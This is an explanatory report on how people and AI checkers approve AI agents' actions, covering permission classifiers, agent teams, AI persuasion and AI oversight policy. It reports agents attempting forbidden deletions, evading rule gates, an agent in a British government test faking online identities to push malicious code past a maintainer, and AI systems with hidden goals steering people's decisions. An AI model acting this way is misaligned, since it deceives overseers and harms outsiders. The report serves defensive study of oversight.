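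Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Such rules can let people decide before they are busy, but this group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. The group blocked only about 40% of overreach.

Fatigue can't explain this, because the rule-writers saw fewer prompts than the people who approved everything. Writing rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, much as Sagan's guards take more risks because they have a backup. Yan didn't test that explanation, and recruited some of the rule-writers after random assignment had ended. Participants reported a high sense of control under every arrangement, so an approver's sense of control is a poor guide to how much they catch.

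Asking people to review more actions can make the outcome less safe if they tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a tiring reviewer, and Anthropic's figures can illustrate it. Suppose a filter forwards only a few requests, including 60% of the dangerous ones, and the approver blocks 17% of those, as testers did early in a session. Together they stop about 10% of dangerous actions. An approver who sees every request but tires and blocks only 5% of the dangerous ones stops half as many. However, if the filter forwards less than about 30% of the dangerous actions, the tired approver stops more.

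### What the AI checkers miss

An AI checker doesn't tire, but it has other weaknesses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier checking the agent's actions reads the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse when it could also read the explanations and tool output.

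The classifier works in two stages. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one looks again at the flagged actions and can release them. An action therefore goes ahead if either stage approves it, which makes the arrangement what Sah and Stiglitz called a polyarchy, and the results fit their theory:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
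| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Agents had attempted these 52 dangerous actions in real sessions at Anthropic. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems.

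Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates where the user's permission is unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced 128 requests with an obvious goal but unstated limits. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used these requests to test the AI checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it may delete only the user's own. The agent tries to delete someone else's, and the checker allows it.

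In the first run, the three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's permission. For 132 of these 143 actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
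|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

Stating the rules helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When Yang and colleagues gave the agents the full rules and reran all the tasks, none of them attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. More powerful checkers were no substitute for stating the rules. With a stronger model, Claude Code's misses fell from ten out of 24 to one, but only because the model refused to give any verdict at the second stage, which the software treats as a block.

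These tasks were ambiguous by design, so the miss rates don't describe ordinary work. The ambiguity helps explain why the same kind of checker could catch 89% of the commands in Anthropic's trial. Anyone with the right training can recognize a clearly dangerous command, but only the user, or someone who knows the project, can tell whether the agent may delete a particular file. A human approver can help with that second kind of decision if the prompt shows whose file it is.

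*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier command. Even when told the rules, the models that Yang and colleagues tested missed 60% of forbidden cancellations when they couldn't read that output, and 4% when they could. Hiding tool output from a checker protects the checker from manipulation, but can also remove facts it needs.

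### Can an AI be the second person?

OpenAI describes its AI reviewer as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who approves an action, not which actions need approval. The more the reviewer's errors overlap with the agent's, the less useful its approval is as a second check.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues argue in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that AI models trained on similar data, unlike separate human reviewers, probably share many blind spots and fall for the same malicious inputs. Their agenda draws on interviews and a workshop with security and AI experts. They advise organizations not to use one agent's review of another as the main safeguard, and prefer human review, limits built into hardware, or mathematical proof that a system can't do certain things. Some of them disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services.

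Anthropic's trial doesn't refute this argument, because the researchers planted the dangerous commands. An AI checker may easily spot a planted command, yet share the misjudgment that leads a similar model to delete someone else's files. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the agents chose the forbidden actions themselves, and checkers from the same companies approved most of them. But missing rules, rather than shared blind spots, explain much of this, since the checkers blocked most of the same actions once they had the rules.

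An independent person also adds little as a second checker if they aren't paying attention. If an AI checker misses 11% of dangerous actions, adding an independent person who misses 86%, as the testers did, leaves about 9.5% undetected. Adding a second AI that also misses 11% leaves about 9.0%, even if the two AIs' misses have a correlation of 0.8. The person regains the advantage when an attacker is involved, because an input designed to fool one AI model may fool a similar one every time.

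A company can avoid the problem by not using an AI as the approver at all. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, divides the work among a planner that proposes actions, a gate that applies fixed rules, an executor that carries out what the gate approves, and an auditor that reviews the records. The agent can't edit the gate, the rules or the records. Jing tested versions of the design with 54 harmless tasks and 117 attempts to get a forbidden action past the rules, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual form:

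| Arrangement | Forbidden actions let through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the text of each command | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Separating the duties stopped about two-thirds of the successful attacks without blocking any harmless tasks. The sandbox stopped most of the rest, but it caused all the refusals of harmless tasks because it blocked some locations that the gate's rules allowed. Like the distance between two missile switches, a sandbox limits what can happen even if someone misjudges the action.

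The tests also exposed design flaws that Jing had missed. At first, an agent could get a file approved and then change it before it ran. Jing therefore tied each approval to the exact contents of the file and made it usable only once, much as Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed. Jing also fixed a bug that lost almost a third of the entries when eight processes wrote to the records at once. An auditor of AI agents needs complete records, just as a bank needs a complete ledger to reconcile its accounts.

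Jing also asked three AI models to judge 150 of the cases, with instructions to require approval for anything dangerous. The models let through 78% of the explicitly dangerous operations. That figure includes cases where a model asked for confirmation, on the assumption that an unsupervised agent would grant its own request. The models would have done better with a human available to answer.

These results come from one researcher's own tests on a single computer, and Jing did not test agents that collude. Fixed rules also have limits even with a sandbox. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, notes that they require people to specify their policies exactly, while AI checkers are vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them. The fixed rules could not have protected the experiment files unless someone had first recorded who owned them.

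### A safety lead for a team of agents

Dividing work among agents can also leave no agent responsible for the overall result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, they had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose how much safety to give up.

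With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well the same model behaves alone.

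Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviors, the average gap shrank from 24 points to four.

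They then tried several remedies. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the instructions told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. This fits the warning from Gekker and colleagues, though these reviewers seem to have failed more because they took a narrow view of their job than because they shared a blind spot. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work either, nor did requiring them to report concerns to the manager.

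Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was about 26 percentage points higher on average than with an ordinary team, though the effect was uneven on two of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined the safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, which raised the share by about 32 points. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making all the agents more cautious without making them test more.

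Like a pilot in command, the safety lead had both responsibility for the outcome and the authority to act on it. The programmers who were told to report concerns had a duty to do so but no power to decide, rather like the flight engineer at Tenerife. Unlike a captain, who may have only seconds to act, the safety lead could test and repair the software before anyone used it. It also corrected other agents' work without having to approve each of their actions, so the experiment doesn't test whether an AI makes a good second approver.

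The evidence has other limits. Srinivasan and colleagues, some of whom work for Anthropic, used only Anthropic's models. On the news recommender, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap consistently for only one model. Teams were judged against a single agent, so the remedies could bring a team back to that agent's standard, but the results couldn't establish whether the standard was high enough. The safety lead was responsible only in that its instructions assigned it a job. If the sepsis software had gone into use and patients had died, the people who deployed it would have had to answer for the deaths.

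## Evidence that AI systems can persuade the people who must approve

People who supervise AI agents miss dangerous requests even when the agent doesn't try to persuade them. An agent that can hold a conversation could also argue for its request, answer objections and ask again. Researchers have tested how well AI models argue in several large randomized experiments, though most concerned politics or quiz questions rather than approvals.

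### AI models against paid human persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,242 people, most of whom took a ten-question quiz that paid money for correct answers. During the quiz, most of them chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

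Quiz takers chose Claude's suggested answer 67.5% of the time and a human persuader's 59.9% of the time. The gap was wider when the suggested answer was wrong. They chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human, even though the researchers had warned them that their partner's input might not be helpful. Unlike the human persuaders' influence, Claude's faded over the ten questions, perhaps because people who noticed it make an error became warier.

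More recent experiments compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI model. Skilled persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, were also paid to research the issues.

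| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then had about eight hours of coaching. They could practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

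Earlier results were more mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some studies had rated AI as persuasive as humans or more so, while others had rated it less persuasive, largely depending on the context. In a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about its opponent. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), this raised the odds of persuading the opponent by 81%. An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), found no statistically significant advantage without that information.

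### What made the models persuasive

The AI models that beat the debaters wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the model lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate.

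*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation with an even larger set of experiments, which tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, and extra training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

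Models also tended to be less accurate in the more persuasive settings. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, roughly twice the average. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to make up information made more false claims without changing more minds. Accuracy may have fallen because the models were producing many claims quickly.

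Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Approvers would also struggle to notice inaccurate claims. If checking one claim takes a minute, checking a justification with 37 claims takes 37 minutes, and the agent can write another justification in seconds.

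### From a changed opinion to a signature

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did, because someone can change their opinion without agreeing to act. Their 14,779 British participants talked with an AI model for about seven minutes and could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

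Different settings produced the largest changes in opinion and the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Packing the conversation with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of the eight strategies tested at getting signatures. So the opinion experiments are a poor guide to how often an approver would say yes. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, which is worrying for approvals because approvers who accept 97% of requests start out inclined to agree.

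AI has also persuaded people to give away money. In the last of the studies with expert persuaders, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

An approver who releases $40 million to a thief could lose their job, so approvers have more reason to be careful than someone signing a petition, who risks very little. But approvers are more exposed to persuasive messages than the public, because reading an agent's requests is part of their job. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through a long persuasive conversation unless they were paid to.

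In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) put 120 people in a position closer to the approver's. Participants made simulated decisions, such as which candidate to hire and whether to give a coding agent access to their files. When the AI system had a hidden goal, 65.4% of decisions favored that goal. This figure overstates the effect of persuasion, since some participants might have made the same choice anyway, and they had nothing of their own at stake.

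Approvers might learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, it persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for an assistant that was always right. The researchers chose questions that people found hard, so participants had little knowledge to rely on. An approver may be in the same position when an agent asks for access to an unfamiliar system, and may never hear whether granting it was a mistake.

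According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), most research on AI persuasion has concerned public policy and used American or British participants. The models also argued for a position because researchers had told them to. An agent at work usually has no such instruction, but it may need someone's approval to finish its task.

### An agent that vouched for its own code

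In July 2026 this happened by accident outside the laboratory. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could solve a security challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 test runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

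In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The agent created several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. One identity claimed to have reviewed the code independently, according to technical findings that Willison (2026) quotes. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that another user publicly identified the code as malicious. The maintainer refused to approve it.

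The agent had invented a second person to vouch for its own work, which a two-person rule is meant to prevent. The attempt failed because the invented reviewer could only recommend the code. A real person still had to accept it, and could examine the code itself as well as the agent's claims about it.

AISI advises caution in interpreting the incident. It had deliberately switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and given the agents open internet access. It had also misconfigured some tasks, which led the agent to believe wrongly that there was no permitted solution. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to deceive outsiders, and AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. But in some runs agents exceeded their limits even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

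Outside experts disagree about how surprising this was. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and emphasizes the role of the people who set up the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, is more worried because models from several developers have behaved similarly, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

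One refusal is weak evidence of how often maintainers would refuse. AISI judged that some of the attempts came close to succeeding, and that they were stopped by alert people rather than by a technical safeguard that could be relied on to stop a more capable agent.

### The video call at Arup

People have also used AI to fake the second person. The thieves at Bangladesh Bank got around the approvers with stolen log-ins, but the criminals who targeted the engineering firm Arup in January 2024 needed an employee's cooperation. According to *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong Government's written reply to a legislator, the employee received an email that seemed to be from the head office's chief financial officer in Britain and invited him to a video conference about confidential transactions.

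HKFP (2024) reported that police said everyone else on the call was an impersonation. The employee was suspicious at first but set his doubts aside. He followed instructions because the people on the screen looked like the real ones, according to RTHK (2024), and made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, puts the loss at $25.6 million. The employee discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

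The criminals had recorded the video in advance, so nobody on the call could respond to the employee. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by text message. The employee might have exposed the fraud by asking an unexpected question, but that might not work against a fake that can answer.

Seeing several colleagues on the call made the request look as if others had already agreed to it. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment that applied similar pressure by adding an AI agent that appeared to be persuaded during the conversation.

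### Two approvers and one AI-written account

Even if two approvers decide independently, a more persuasive requester has a larger relative advantage against the pair than against either approver alone. Suppose each approver accepts bad requests as often as the quiz takers chose wrong answers. Both would then accept about 12.5% of bad requests from a human persuader (0.354 × 0.354) and about 21% from Claude. Claude's 29% advantage over a human in misleading one person would become a 67% advantage in misleading two. Quiz answers aren't approvals, so these figures only illustrate how the advantage multiplies.

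The pair does worse still if both approvers rely on the same description of a request. With a correlation of 0.5 in the joint-miss formula, they would accept about 33% of Claude's bad requests. Their misses can be correlated even if they work in separate rooms and never speak. For example, if the agent's summary of a payment omits that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday, neither approver can learn of the change from the summary.

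Asking several AI models to check the account doesn't necessarily fix this. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measured how often three copies of a model all misread what a teammate was doing. A single copy of a weaker model was wrong 32% of the time, compared with 11% for a stronger one. But all three copies were wrong together 16% of the time for the weaker model and still 9% for the stronger one. If the stronger model's copies had made independent errors, all three would have been wrong only about 0.15% of the time.

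Agreement among AI advisers can be very misleading. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If they erred independently, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.5, all 14 were wrong about once in 66 questions, and an approver would have seen only a unanimous answer.

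However, shared AI advice can make people less likely to err together. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment reported in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), AI help during the task cut a measure of shared errors from about 47 to 26, and the accuracy of majority votes rose from 70.5% to 82.6%. Presumably the AI corrected mistakes that many people were already making. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) notes that a model's biases spread through a group only if people absorb them. The risk of shared errors is greatest when the shared account comes from the party that wants approval, because its omissions will probably favor the request.

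A company could shield at least one of its two approvers from the agent's explanations, as Anthropic does with its automated checker.

### Separate information and direct contact

The best evidence for giving approvers separate information comes from cases. Société Générale caught Kerviel by asking the bank he had named, and Arup's employee uncovered the fraud by asking head office. The experiment by Jones and colleagues also supports this, since people learned to discount a bad assistant once they had the correct answers from another source. But none of these persuasion experiments tested two approvers with different sources of information, so it is unknown how much protection the second source adds.

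Approvers lose information if they never hear the agent's reasons. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) points out that people who commit to a judgment in private can contribute independent information, but early advice can give them knowledge they lack. A company could get some of both benefits by having an approver record a provisional decision based on the company's own records, then read the agent's case and record any change. Managers could then see how often approvers changed a refusal to an approval after reading the agent's case. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a related method, in which a person and an AI system judge a case independently and their answer stands if they agree.

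A separate AI model can also watch the conversation and warn the approver privately. In the study by Wachowiak and colleagues, such warnings cut the share of decisions that matched the manipulative system's goal from 65.4% to 30.4%, even though the model giving them was weaker than the one it watched. The warnings also made people somewhat too cautious, and the success rate of honest assistants fell by 8.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that warnings help against pressure and slanted arguments, but a model that sees only the conversation can't detect a false account number in it.

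Training people seems to make them a little harder to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a short exercise on how AI models work cut the odds of successful persuasion by about 42%, though the result was barely statistically significant.

Calling the other approver on a number already on file is a good defense against impersonation. Hong Kong police give similar advice about video and audio requests for money. At Arup, such a check exposed the fraud, but only after the money had gone. No one has measured how many frauds these calls prevent.

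A phone call won't help much if the colleague is real but has been deceived by the same false account. It may even do harm, as the chats did in Horten's bribery game, unless both approvers have already recorded their decisions. Once they have, each can use the call to confirm that the other approved and to ask what evidence the other saw.

### Fixed refusals, delays and shorter arguments

A fixed refusal rule removes some decisions from discussion. A bank might refuse every payment to an account added the same day, however good the explanation. The evidence that such rules protect against persuasion is indirect. Jing's tests showed that fixed rules can stop many forbidden actions, but the agents in those tests were trying to get past software, not to persuade a person.

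A two-person rule is also weaker if an agent can keep asking after a refusal. Suppose a company lets any two of ten approvers authorize an action, and each would independently accept a particular bad request 30% of the time. If the first refusal is final, the request succeeds 9% of the time. If the agent can ask all ten, it gets at least two approvals about 85% of the time. The company could therefore make the rule much stronger by making the first refusal final, without hiring anyone or improving the approvers' judgment.

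A fixed rule is weakest where it allows exceptions. The criminals who defrauded Arup said the transactions were confidential, which gave the employee a reason not to check with colleagues. If a company waives its rule in emergencies, a persuasive requester has a reason to claim there is one. Someone who doesn't rely on the requester's account should decide whether the emergency is real.

Delaying an approval is a limited defense against persuasion because the effects can take months to fade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. No company can hold a payment that long, and waiting overnight would probably leave much of the effect in place.

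The better argument for a delay is that it gives people time to check. If Arup had held each large transfer for a day, the employee could have contacted head office before most of the money left. A delay helps only if the company uses the time to look for new facts and the agent can't use it to send more arguments.

Limiting how much an agent can write has better experimental support. Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies removed its lead over coached debaters. Removing the conversation also helps, since talking with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from one. A company could replace the chat with a short form that states the action, the amount and the recipient, with no space for arguments. Even so, the coached debaters moved opinions by nearly 10 points, so an AI held to their level would still be persuasive. The limits were also tested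 on opinions, and the number of facts people heard affected their opinions much more than whether they signed.

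## Where AI policy has copied or abandoned these designs

A company can keep an agent's arguments from its approvers, or make the agent wait, even when no law requires it. Lawmakers and diplomats have mostly asked for less. Their rules reserve a decision to people but rarely specify what those people must know or how long they may take. A European clause on face recognition comes closest to a bank's dual control, and AI companies have written similar rules for access to their own models. The FAA has proposed eliminating the pilot-in-command role for many drone flights.

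### Two people to confirm a face match

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets extra requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include remote biometric identification systems, which recognize people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical traits with a database. Software that unlocks a phone doesn't count, because it only checks that someone is who they claim to be.

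Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14* bars an organization from acting on a biometric match until "at least two natural persons" with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The Danish football club Brøndby, for example, has used face recognition since 2019 to spot banned fans at its stadium. Under this rule, two employees would each have to check a face-recognition match before the club turned anyone away.

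The word "separately" means that the two people should check the match independently, and because both must confirm it, either can veto it. Elsewhere, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output. It also lets them halt the system with a stop button or something similar, a power closer to a captain's authority than to dual control. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each match, so an investigator can find out who approved a wrong one.

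The Act doesn't require either person to have information beyond what the system shows them, so two guards looking at the same pair of photographs could satisfy the two-person check. The Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the check as an "enhanced human oversight requirement" but states that it should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. The two people may work for the same organization, and one may be the system's operator.

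A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows why separate information matters. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after face-recognition software matched a frame from a shop's security video to his driver's license photograph. A security contractor had seemed to confirm the match by picking Williams out of a set of photographs, but she hadn't witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a face-recognition match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo lineup. They need independent evidence, which Article 14(5) does not require.

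Suppose 20,000 fans enter a stadium and the software wrongly matches 20 of them (one in 1,000) to the list of banned people. If a single employee checks the matches and accepts 30% of the false ones, the club turns away six innocent fans. If a second employee with the same error rate must also agree, the club turns away about two when their errors are independent, and about four when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation could well be high, because the software tends to mismatch people who look alike, and the same likeness may fool both employees.

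The rule's emphasis on competence is sensible. In a 2015 experiment, White and colleagues asked people to review candidate matches produced by face-recognition software. Students made errors on more than half the searches for adults, and passport officers who used such software at work did no better. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate. Replacing two ordinary employees with two examiners might therefore prevent more errors than adding a third employee, but few football clubs will have an examiner.

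### The exemption for police and borders

The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law "considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". The organizations whose mistakes can do the most harm may therefore be exempt. Where such a law exists, police could arrest a suspect without the two checks that a club would need before turning away a fan.

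The Act does place other controls on police, who generally need permission from a judge or an independent authority to use live face recognition in a public place. In an urgent case, they can start first and request permission within 24 hours. This permission covers the decision to run a search but not the decision to act on a match, and a judge who approves a search can't know whether a later match will be right. The Act also bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, but one officer's judgment could satisfy that requirement.

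A practical argument for the exemption is that an officer, like a captain, sometimes can't wait for a second opinion. An officer who gets a match for a dangerous suspect in a crowded station may have only seconds before the person disappears. This urgency justifies letting one officer stop someone and ask for identification. It is a weaker reason for letting one officer decide on an arrest or deportation hours later, when a colleague would have time to check.

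No one has had to comply with the two-person rule yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it. The new date for this group of systems is December 2, 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Until then, the rule shows only what its drafters wanted, because no one can yet observe how two verifiers behave under it.

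### Two people for access to model weights

AI companies have copied the two-person rule more directly, to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the theft, like a Fedwire transfer, is practically irreversible.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) urged developers to adopt two-party control for every system used to develop, train or run their most advanced models, citing the example of a vault that needs two keys. No employee would have permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a colleague, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time. When Anthropic raised its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 controls. In 2024, OpenAI said that several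 people must approve access to the storage that holds its research models' weights.

Under these rules, a colleague usually approves access to weights for a period of time, whereas a bank's verifier releases one payment with a known amount and recipient. Once approved, the engineer may work alone. The Air Force would not allow that near a nuclear weapon, where the second person has to stay and watch.

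Anthropic therefore also limits how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the model weights, a control that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Because the files are very large, stealing them would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice.

Anthropic's May 2025 security standard also made a limited commitment. It covered "basic" insider risk, from employees with no access to the systems that process weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, including anyone who had such access or could request it. Two-party authorization applies to these same people and may still stop some of them, but Anthropic did not commit to stopping them all.

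Nobody approves most uses of the weights, because the software has to read them whenever a customer sends the model a question, and two people can't approve each reading. The company instead has to control who can change the software, since a small alteration might send the weights somewhere else. By the test Wu and colleagues propose, a two-person rule for engineers gives little protection if one person, or one AI agent, can update that software alone.

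Neither company's description gave the number of requests approvers refuse or the time they spend on each. It is also unclear how much an approver has to know about the work. An engineer who asks the colleague at the next desk for access will probably get it, and the requester supplies the business reason. OpenAI also reported using GPT-4 to suggest which access permission an employee needed, while leaving the approval to people. If the suggested permission is too broad, the employee and the approver may both accept it.

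### What nuclear-armed states have promised

The nuclear commitments on AI concern a much rarer decision and are far less specific. On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the nonbinding resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. It demands that people keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons and carry warnings and orders, including any that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

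The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favor. Yet seven of them have made commitments of their own or endorsed the principle, as the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records:

| State | Vote on resolution 80/23 | What it has said about human control |
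|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | A human stays "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| United Kingdom | Against | Human political control of its weapons "at all times" |
| France | Against | Human control of actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use |
| Russia | Against | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" |
| China | Abstained | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
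| India | Abstained | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Supports human control over decisions on use |
| Israel | Against | No commitment listed |
| North Korea | Against | No commitment listed |

They objected mostly to the resolution, not to the principle. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that the United States, Britain and France wanted the text to acknowledge AI's possible benefits for nuclear command systems. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the text covered too few of the risks and ignored differences in how countries manage their weapons.

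The best known of these commitments dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France also covers the actions that inform the decision and those that carry it out. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, the 2024 commitment would still be met, because a human made the decision. Under the 2022 commitment, one could at least ask who checked the warning.

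The US defense act for fiscal year 2025 also contains a commitment, in section 1638 (reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). Under this statement of policy, AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's order to use nuclear weapons takes "positive human actions". The policy also mentions the systems that verify whether an order is genuine. The section therefore protects execution, such as the turning of keys, more clearly than judgment. It sets no procedure or penalty and leaves the president's sole authority unchanged.

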